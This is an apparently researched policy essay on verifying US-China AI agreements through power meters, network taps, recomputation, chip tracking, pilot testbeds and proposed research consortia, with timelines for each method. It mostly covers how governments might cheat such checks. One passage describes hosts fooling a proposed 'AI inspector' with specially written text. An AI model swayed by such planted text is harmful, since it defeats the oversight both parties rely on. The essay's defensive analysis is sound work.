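Power meters can help show how hard chips are working, because chips draw more electricity when they work harder. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they may perform more operations than the developer declares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A cheater could falsely describe undeclared work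 as this kind of repetition.

Power readings alone are also easy to fake. Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise training as inference by running it perhaps 20 percent more slowly, a delay it could easily tolerate. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the power use of an approved job. The inspector would then need to see the code again only if the readings changed.

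An operator could also keep an undeclared model in memory and use it between declared jobs. To rule this out, the verifier can fill the memory with random data that the computer cannot compress, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. If a hidden file takes up 10 percent of the memory, a tenth of the random data will be missing, and 44 requests will have a 99 percent chance of including a missing piece. Cankaya expects filling the working memory of a few hundred chips to take tens of minutes, and their solid-state drives to take hours. The chips cannot do other work during that time.

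The computer might defeat the check by storing the missing data on another machine and fetching it when asked, so the verifier has to measure how quickly it replies. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can reliably distinguish them. Disconnecting the other machines would also solve the problem but cause more disruption.

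All these methods depend on physical security. Cankaya proposes using guards and cameras to record who enters the data center and which machines they touch, and sensors to detect suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors would take away randomly chosen optical parts for examination, so the operator would need spares ready to install.

A limit on large training runs might not require such detailed records. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer questions in text mostly send out words. Inspectors could let groups of about 128 chips communicate freely but restrict the connections between groups. Scher and Thiergart think technicians could do this with slightly modified networking equipment, without anyone reading the operator's code. The limits could interfere with permitted work on images and video, and would become less effective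 if developers learned to train models with less communication.

### Six layers and several timetables

Baker and colleagues organize the available methods into six layers, so that a cheater who defeats one still has to get past the others. The first three are security features inside chips, network taps, and power meters and other physical sensors. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider the layers largely independent and think each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

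Three fully independent layers, each with a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, would together catch it 87.5 percent of the time. But network taps and power sensors would probably both need a trusted facility to analyze their data, so a spy or a design flaw in that facility could weaken both. The layers that rely on people have different weaknesses, so they would add protection even if none of them worked very well. Baker and colleagues also expect that governments could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

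Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how long various methods would take to develop:

| Method | Estimated research and development time |
|---|---:|
| Limits on communication between groups of chips | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Under 1 year |
| Recognizing approved work from power use and similar readings | Under 2 years |
| Repeating samples of declared work | 1–5 years |
| Secure modules in or beside chips | 2–5 years |

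The short estimate for compute accounting is a little misleading because the accounts depend on other methods to confirm the work. Scher and Thiergart add that governments needing verification sooner could accept more intrusive inspections in place of unfinished technology. For example, inspectors could read the code if the host allowed it.

Harack and colleagues deliberately made difficult assumptions, including that armed forces will use AI for secret work and that an agreement may have to cover that work. They still expect a complete system to take only a few years of serious effort, and they suggest several months for individual devices. They leave open how difficult and expensive it would be to install network equipment on a large scale.

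Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, preferably less than 1 percent. For $10 billion of hardware, that would be less than $1 billion, preferably less than $100 million. These are design targets, not forecasts. Nobody has yet built the complete system, and guards and inspectors would add costs every year.

The proposals also differ on how developers will train future models. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. Cankaya expects huge single sites to make this unnecessary, and suggests monitoring random samples of the traffic between sites if developers do it anyway. Cankaya may be right about ordinary commercial training, but an agreement would give cheaters a new reason to use small sites, even inefficient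 ones.

### The pilots of 2026

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that comes close to the basic scheme. Its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes installing network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and using DiFR to check the recorded work. Amodo is also studying power readings, memory erasure and the design of the taps. It hopes to learn whether optical splitters work reliably at the very high speeds of the connections between AI chips. If they do not, verifiers may have to rely on taps at the data center's entrance, which reveal less about training.

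The startup Lucid Computing is concentrating on attacks against verification equipment. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid is fitting equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, that continue to do the institute's normal work. The equipment has to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded.

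The institute directs a separate team that will try to defeat the system, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. The attackers will try to replace the memory chips that hold the firmware, forge the chips' signed reports, falsify power readings and send data by hidden routes. Lucid has promised to publish the results even if the attacks succeed.

Lucid also set several targets in advance, which the START tagging program mostly did not do. Its power readings should measure the amount of computing to within 10 percent, and the system should detect any unauthorized movement of the chips and any network traffic above an agreed level. Lucid must also fix every serious software vulnerability the attackers find. A 10 percent error is tolerable for 16 chips, but if all the meters in a 100,000-chip data center were wrong by that much in the same direction, the work of 10,000 chips could go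 unnoticed. Random errors would largely cancel out, so the tests should measure both kinds of error.

Lucid's first version relies partly on confidential computing and signed reports from the chips, so it will not show whether two rivals can verify each other's computing without trusting the chips. Lucid plans to add recomputation later. It also invites other researchers to test equipment at a site in Sunnyvale, California. According to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the site has one cabinet installed, and Lucid cannot yet guarantee that any AI chips will be available there.

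Neither company reported results when it described its pilot. If Lucid's 18 months began in the summer of 2026, they will end around the start of 2028. An Amodo review of the field, which Lucid cites, found good progress on recomputation algorithms. It rated the security of the recomputing machines, the installation of taps, and physical security as "not on track," and found that nobody had begun testing recomputation against attackers.

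No proposal or pilot has yet shown that a complete system works in a frontier data center, that it could resist a government's best engineers, or that two rival governments would accept the same audit room. Lucid says the hardest parts in a frontier data center would be the number of devices and the checks on their installation. Even after a successful test on 16 chips, engineers would still have to expand the system more than 6,000-fold for a site with 100,000.

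### Looking for undeclared data centers

Cankaya's design excludes undeclared data centers, and Lucid acknowledges that its equipment cannot monitor them, so neither would close the kind of gap Iraq exploited.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten ways to detect secret training or secret data centers. Governments could use some of them, such as satellites, with little or no help from the suspected country. Others require access for inspectors or depend on rules about the chips.

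Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more promising than searching for buildings. A site with 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That is below the size that Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably find. About 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and ordinary computing uses most of the industry's electricity. A government could hide AI chips in one of these buildings, and might be unwilling to let inspectors search those that handle its military or intelligence data. Chips also do more work per watt each year, so the same amount of secret computing will become harder to find by its power use.

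Suppose a government spread 100,000 chips over 20 such sites. Scher and Thiergart think even a 30 percent increase in the cost of training would not deter the government. Spreading the chips would also make discovery more likely. If each site independently had a 10 percent chance of being found in a year, the chance of at least one being found would be about 88 percent. Each extra site also needs staff, any of whom might talk. But finding one site would not necessarily lead inspectors to the other 19.

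Chips are easier to track from the time they are made, because fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, then use visits and cameras to check that they stay where their owners say they are. Factory counts would miss chips sold before counting began, so Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking existing chips and their resale now. The longer governments wait, the more chips inspectors would have to trace through old invoices and owners' declarations.

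## 2026: Programs and talks to prepare AI verification

Amodo and Lucid are testing equipment for agreements that do not yet exist. Such agreements seemed a little more likely during 2026, as the United States and China began talks on AI risks and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for a coordinated slowdown. But by early December, the two governments had announced nothing about checking how either country uses its AI chips.

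### Talks without a clear owner

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced government talks on AI as a formal result of the summit. Washington issued no matching statement at the time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of which agencies in each country could take part in the talks.

In an earlier attempt at talks, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks ended when the US administration changed. Asia Society blames this mainly on the choice of delegations, which came from diplomatic and White House staffs that could neither test advanced AI models nor tell companies what to do with them.

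The problem was largely the same in 2026. The US government's largest group of experts on testing AI models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models only if companies agree, and it cannot stop a release. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because of an earlier job at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. China also divides responsibility among many agencies, and none clearly has the authority to evaluate advanced models. Asia Society expects at least one to two years of talks, leading to expert exchanges and limited confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty.

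### The July letter

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They urged the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. By early August, the letter had 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

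*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown. They also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had also helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This support could make it easier for researchers to get access to expensive chips, but it does not commit either company to accepting inspections.

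The letter also meant that verification might have to detect automated research, whereas most earlier designs started from a cap on large training runs. Automated research would be harder to recognize, because AI agents that write code and plan experiments are running inference, and the experiments may be many small training jobs.

Amodo gives three examples of claims that a developer might have to prove:

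- its chips are doing only inference
- the model running on them is one that has passed certain tests
- training is following agreed code and data.

The first claim could be true of a data center even while thousands of AI agents inside it designed the next model to be trained elsewhere. The second claim would be more useful, because governments could approve only models they considered safe for research. Amodo asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some verification tools work for only one of them.

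The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a detailed response to the letter in August. It proposes that governments first define which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks. If developers crossed one of those thresholds, they would move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. Inspectors would then have to judge the purpose of the computing as well as the amount. IFP concedes that some such rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one that allows a type of training only if the purpose is to make a model safer.

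An "AI inspector" might help with some of these judgments. Both sides would choose a trusted AI system to read the host's private records and give a short answer, such as whether the host had broken the agreement. They would then erase its memory. The host could try to fool the inspector with specially written text, so IFP expects a constant contest between attackers and defenders and recommends using several methods together.

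### The August plan

IFP says barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by optimistic measures. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to bring more people, hardware and money to the field. The consortium would decide which claims the parties need to verify and by when, then pay research teams to develop the tools.

Access to hardware is a major obstacle. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototyping tens of millions. AI companies and cloud providers would contribute equipment to shared testbeds, where researchers could tamper with it and break it, which few companies would allow in a working data center.

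The consortium would offer small prizes for problems with a clear test of success. An earlier industry competition, ZPrize, paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. Average speeds rose by factors of 2.3 to 11.3, and one category improved 150-fold. An 11.3-fold speedup would cut the 803-second proof for a 13-billion-weight model to about 71 seconds, but researchers would still have to make the proofs reproduce the way AI chips round numbers.

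Prizes could also reward better ways to identify a computing job from power use and similar readings. IFP would reward methods that work even when someone is trying to disguise the job, since identifying an undisguised job may already be easy.

A larger contest would set teams against one another:

1. AI companies, national AI institutes or other groups submit designs for a verification system. Judges look for weaknesses and choose the best designs.
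2. Each winning team receives a small cluster, drawing less than about 1 megawatt, and runs real AI work on it.
3. The teams make mock agreements, such as allowing inference but no training.
4. They win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team broke one.

One megawatt could power roughly 800 H100 chips by Scher and Thiergart's figures, compared with the 16 in Lucid's pilot. The contest could also show how often an honest team triggers a false alarm. IFP acknowledges that it would not reproduce the full skill of a government's spies. Contestants are also unlikely to blackmail an employee or plant a flaw in a chip factory, so the judges would have to assess such attacks without testing them.

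The consortium would then build a data center where outsiders could verify all the work, to test whether the separate tools function together at an acceptable cost. For a different facility, designed to protect model weights from theft, IFP cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a first version and $277 million to $345 million for a larger one. IFP would keep the two facilities separate because verification equipment can give thieves more ways in.

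The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the successor to ARPA, would run its own program to build complete prototypes. The National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science, possibly through a program that already has $1.5 billion to spend over a decade. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centers, which none of the other equipment could monitor.

### Old problems in a new consortium

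The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1991 that nobody was in charge of US verification research, that laboratories had little idea what negotiators needed, and that the research favored devices over studies of complete systems. The consortium would address much of this criticism by setting goals and deadlines at the start, advising diplomats, and testing a whole data center.

Authority is the weaker part of the plan. Like the old Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, CAISI would have to coordinate research that other agencies pay for. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, a staff of 184 and direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official. Without such support, CAISI could publish a timetable but would struggle to enforce it. Even with it, DARPA and the National Science Foundation would control their own budgets. IFP defends this division as a way to try several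 approaches at once, which is reasonable when nobody knows which will work. Someone would still have to make sure the results fit together.

Chip and AI companies know the equipment best, but they would have a conflict of interest because they would help set goals for tools that might one day be used to inspect them. They might favor tools that verify easy claims and leave the most important research unexamined. Government and independent researchers would need enough influence in the consortium to choose the harder claims.

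IFP cites Project Vela as a precedent for the DARPA program. Vela began after test ban talks had opened, so its managers knew roughly what the ban would cover. An AI program starting now would have much less guidance.

Other parts of the plan could make cooperation with China harder. IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and more spying on Chinese regulators and AI company executives. It argues that a longer American lead would provide time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Chinese officials might reasonably see the verification equipment as part of the effort to extend that lead, especially if the agencies that spied on Chinese laboratories also tested the equipment.

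### What governments agreed to

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). On October 8, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the new AI dialogue would first meet, and the spokesperson referred the journalist to the department in charge (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

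The Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian had meanwhile described three possible topics for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss"): a common way to grade AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and bringing more countries into the discussion. Verification was not on the list, but the incident rules could lead to it. The article calls for deadlines for reports and consequences for failing to make them, so each government would want some way to find out about incidents the other had not reported.

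Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the trade talks, said before the November summit he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports this and adds that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to create new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

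Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article describes no method of checking this. An inspector would probably need access to military command systems, and Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to meet severe political resistance. The pledge is therefore more like the 1991 declarations on naval nuclear weapons than a treaty with inspections. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

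On September 29, Trump and several AI companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The companies made these commitments to the American government, so the accord gives other countries no right to check how the companies use their chips.

Governments still fund little verification research. A government-funded team is attacking Lucid's test system, but neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have announced a research program on the scale IFP proposed. Congress may soon require location checks on exported chips, mainly to stop smuggling.

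### A joint paper in November

On November 24, twelve researchers, including Chinese and American specialists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries might verify AI commitments. They examine how governments could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they consider complementary.

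If both countries agreed that only approved models could help with AI research, they could combine these approaches to check compliance. For oversight, auditors could read a company's records and interview its staff. For proof, the company's computers could produce cryptographic evidence that an approved model had generated a particular result. Infrastructure monitoring, with power meters and network taps, could show whether the data center had enough spare capacity to run another model. Each approach would help fill gaps left by the others, since staff might lie to the auditors and the proof would cover only the results the company chose to submit.

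Shih and colleagues also consider how to do research that both countries can trust. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that acceptable arrangements will require more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. Work on warhead detectors suggests that those discussions would have to settle each side's requests for a say in the design, samples to take apart, and permission to publish, or at least report, the weaknesses it finds.

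IFP recognizes that American involvement could make other governments trust the equipment less. It would prefer that several governments take part in the research or be able to observe it, but it considers a quick start more important than international support. That may be right for early prototypes, but leaving China out of developing a finished system could waste the time saved, because Chinese engineers might insist on redesigning anything they had not helped to develop.

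*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that joint research carries its own risks, but also notes that the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment helped arms control progress. The two countries could begin with simple equipment such as optical splitters and seals, which would teach a rival little about building better AI. China would also have useful experience to contribute. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models that China has developed over the past four years.

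The research would have to include Chinese chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to develop its own. A method tested only on Nvidia hardware might therefore miss a growing share of Chinese computing.

### One, three and five years

If governments began paying for serious work in January 2027, the published estimates would suggest roughly this timetable:

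| Possibly ready by | Methods | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 (one year) | Declarations, resident inspectors, staff interviews, timed location checks, basic power meters, limits on connections between groups of chips | Whether known chips are near their declared sites, and whether those sites are running very large training jobs |
| End of 2029 (three years) | Network taps with recomputation of inference, recognition of approved jobs from power use | Whether declared inference happened as described |
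| End of 2031 (five years) | Secure modules in new chips, recomputation of samples from large training runs | What many chips have done, with fewer visits |

The 2029 and 2031 dates are especially uncertain because Scher and Thiergart's estimate for recomputation ranged from one to five years. Even if the world's AI compute doubled every year, engineers would have to finish developing secure modules by the end of 2029 for chips with them to make up 75 percent of that compute by the end of 2031. Fifty specialists could not pursue all these projects at once, so a delay in hiring would push back every date.

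AI systems are improving quickly by comparison. The evaluation group METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon," which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. IFP cites a METR estimate from January 2026 that time horizons for software tasks were doubling about every seven months. Suppose the doubling time has since fallen to 3.6 months, and the best public models can now complete 27-hour tasks with a 50% success rate.

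After t months, a time horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d). Starting from 27 hours, this gives

one year: 27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours

three years: 27 × 2^(36/3.6) ≈ 28,000 hours

A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 14 years for the second task. With the older doubling time of seven months, the three-year figure would be about 950 hours, or nearly six months of work. Extending either trend for three years is speculative, but even at the slower rate, AI could take on far longer research projects while engineers were still developing taps and recomputation.

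AI companies have given earlier dates. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, though this may be delayed. If OpenAI meets that goal, governments wanting to limit automated research would have only the methods in the first row of the table. Those methods are best at finding large training runs and could easily miss research that looks like ordinary inference.

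Governments could make up for some of this by giving inspectors much more access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside laboratory and data center staff could already make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. The inspectors could examine the hardware and question employees about their projects. The claim is plausible for a large run at a known site. But American companies would have to let Chinese inspectors watch their researchers at work, and the US government retreated from a similar idea in the 1980s when it considered what Soviet inspectors might see.

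More efficient training could also weaken a threshold before the better tools arrive. IFP says training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold each year. At a tenfold rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 100 in three years, compared with 12,500 if the requirement halved each year.

### Objections to starting early

Money spent before governments agree on a rule may go to the wrong tools. The July letter gives the example of limits on connections between groups of chips. These limits are among the quickest methods to develop and could help enforce a cap on large training runs, but they would do much less to restrict AI agents doing research through inference. Other components, including seals, secure enclosures and network taps, could help verify compliance with either rule, so it makes sense to fund them first. The mock agreements in the proposed contest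 would show which tools still worked after the rule changed.

Verification tools could make surveillance easier. One of IFP's mock agreements would ban using AI for research that makes viruses more dangerous. Enforcing it would require software that examines what customers ask the AI. With small changes, that software could search for political opinions. Amodo wants the parties to agree on a narrow set of claims and keep customer data, model weights and unrelated details hidden. In a treaty, each country would have reason to stop the other from widening the search, but a foreign inspector would have little reason to object if the host government used the software against its own citizens. Domestic law would need to limit who could change the software, what records it kept and for how long.

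Another objection is that better verification would make a slowdown easier to impose. A government that wants to preserve its AI lead may see even verification research as a first step toward limits, much as US officials once avoided sponsoring research on how to verify limits they opposed. IFP replies that an alarmed government without precise tools might resort to shutting down data centers. Fourteen US states were already considering moratoriums on new data centers. Better tools could let governments restrict the most dangerous research while leaving other uses of AI alone.

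That reply accepts part of the objection, because cheaper and more precise limits are more likely to win support. Vice President JD Vance has said he does not know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses this remark to argue for verification research. Reliable verification would remove one of the main reasons for refusing a pause. This gives people who think any pause would be a mistake a reason to oppose the research, while undecided people would gain an option they could decline to use.

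mtslive, in *America First*, questions whether the United States needs China's cooperation at all, since it has the only companies that can produce the most advanced models. Washington could slow those companies through domestic law, which IFP thinks may need no new verification technology. But IFP puts the American lead at only about eight months, and at more than two years in the best case if the government tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. If American developers stopped today and Chinese developers continued at their present pace, they would catch up in about eight months. Governments could use that time to place inspectors and power meters in known data centers, but it would probably be too short to develop and install a secure recomputation system.
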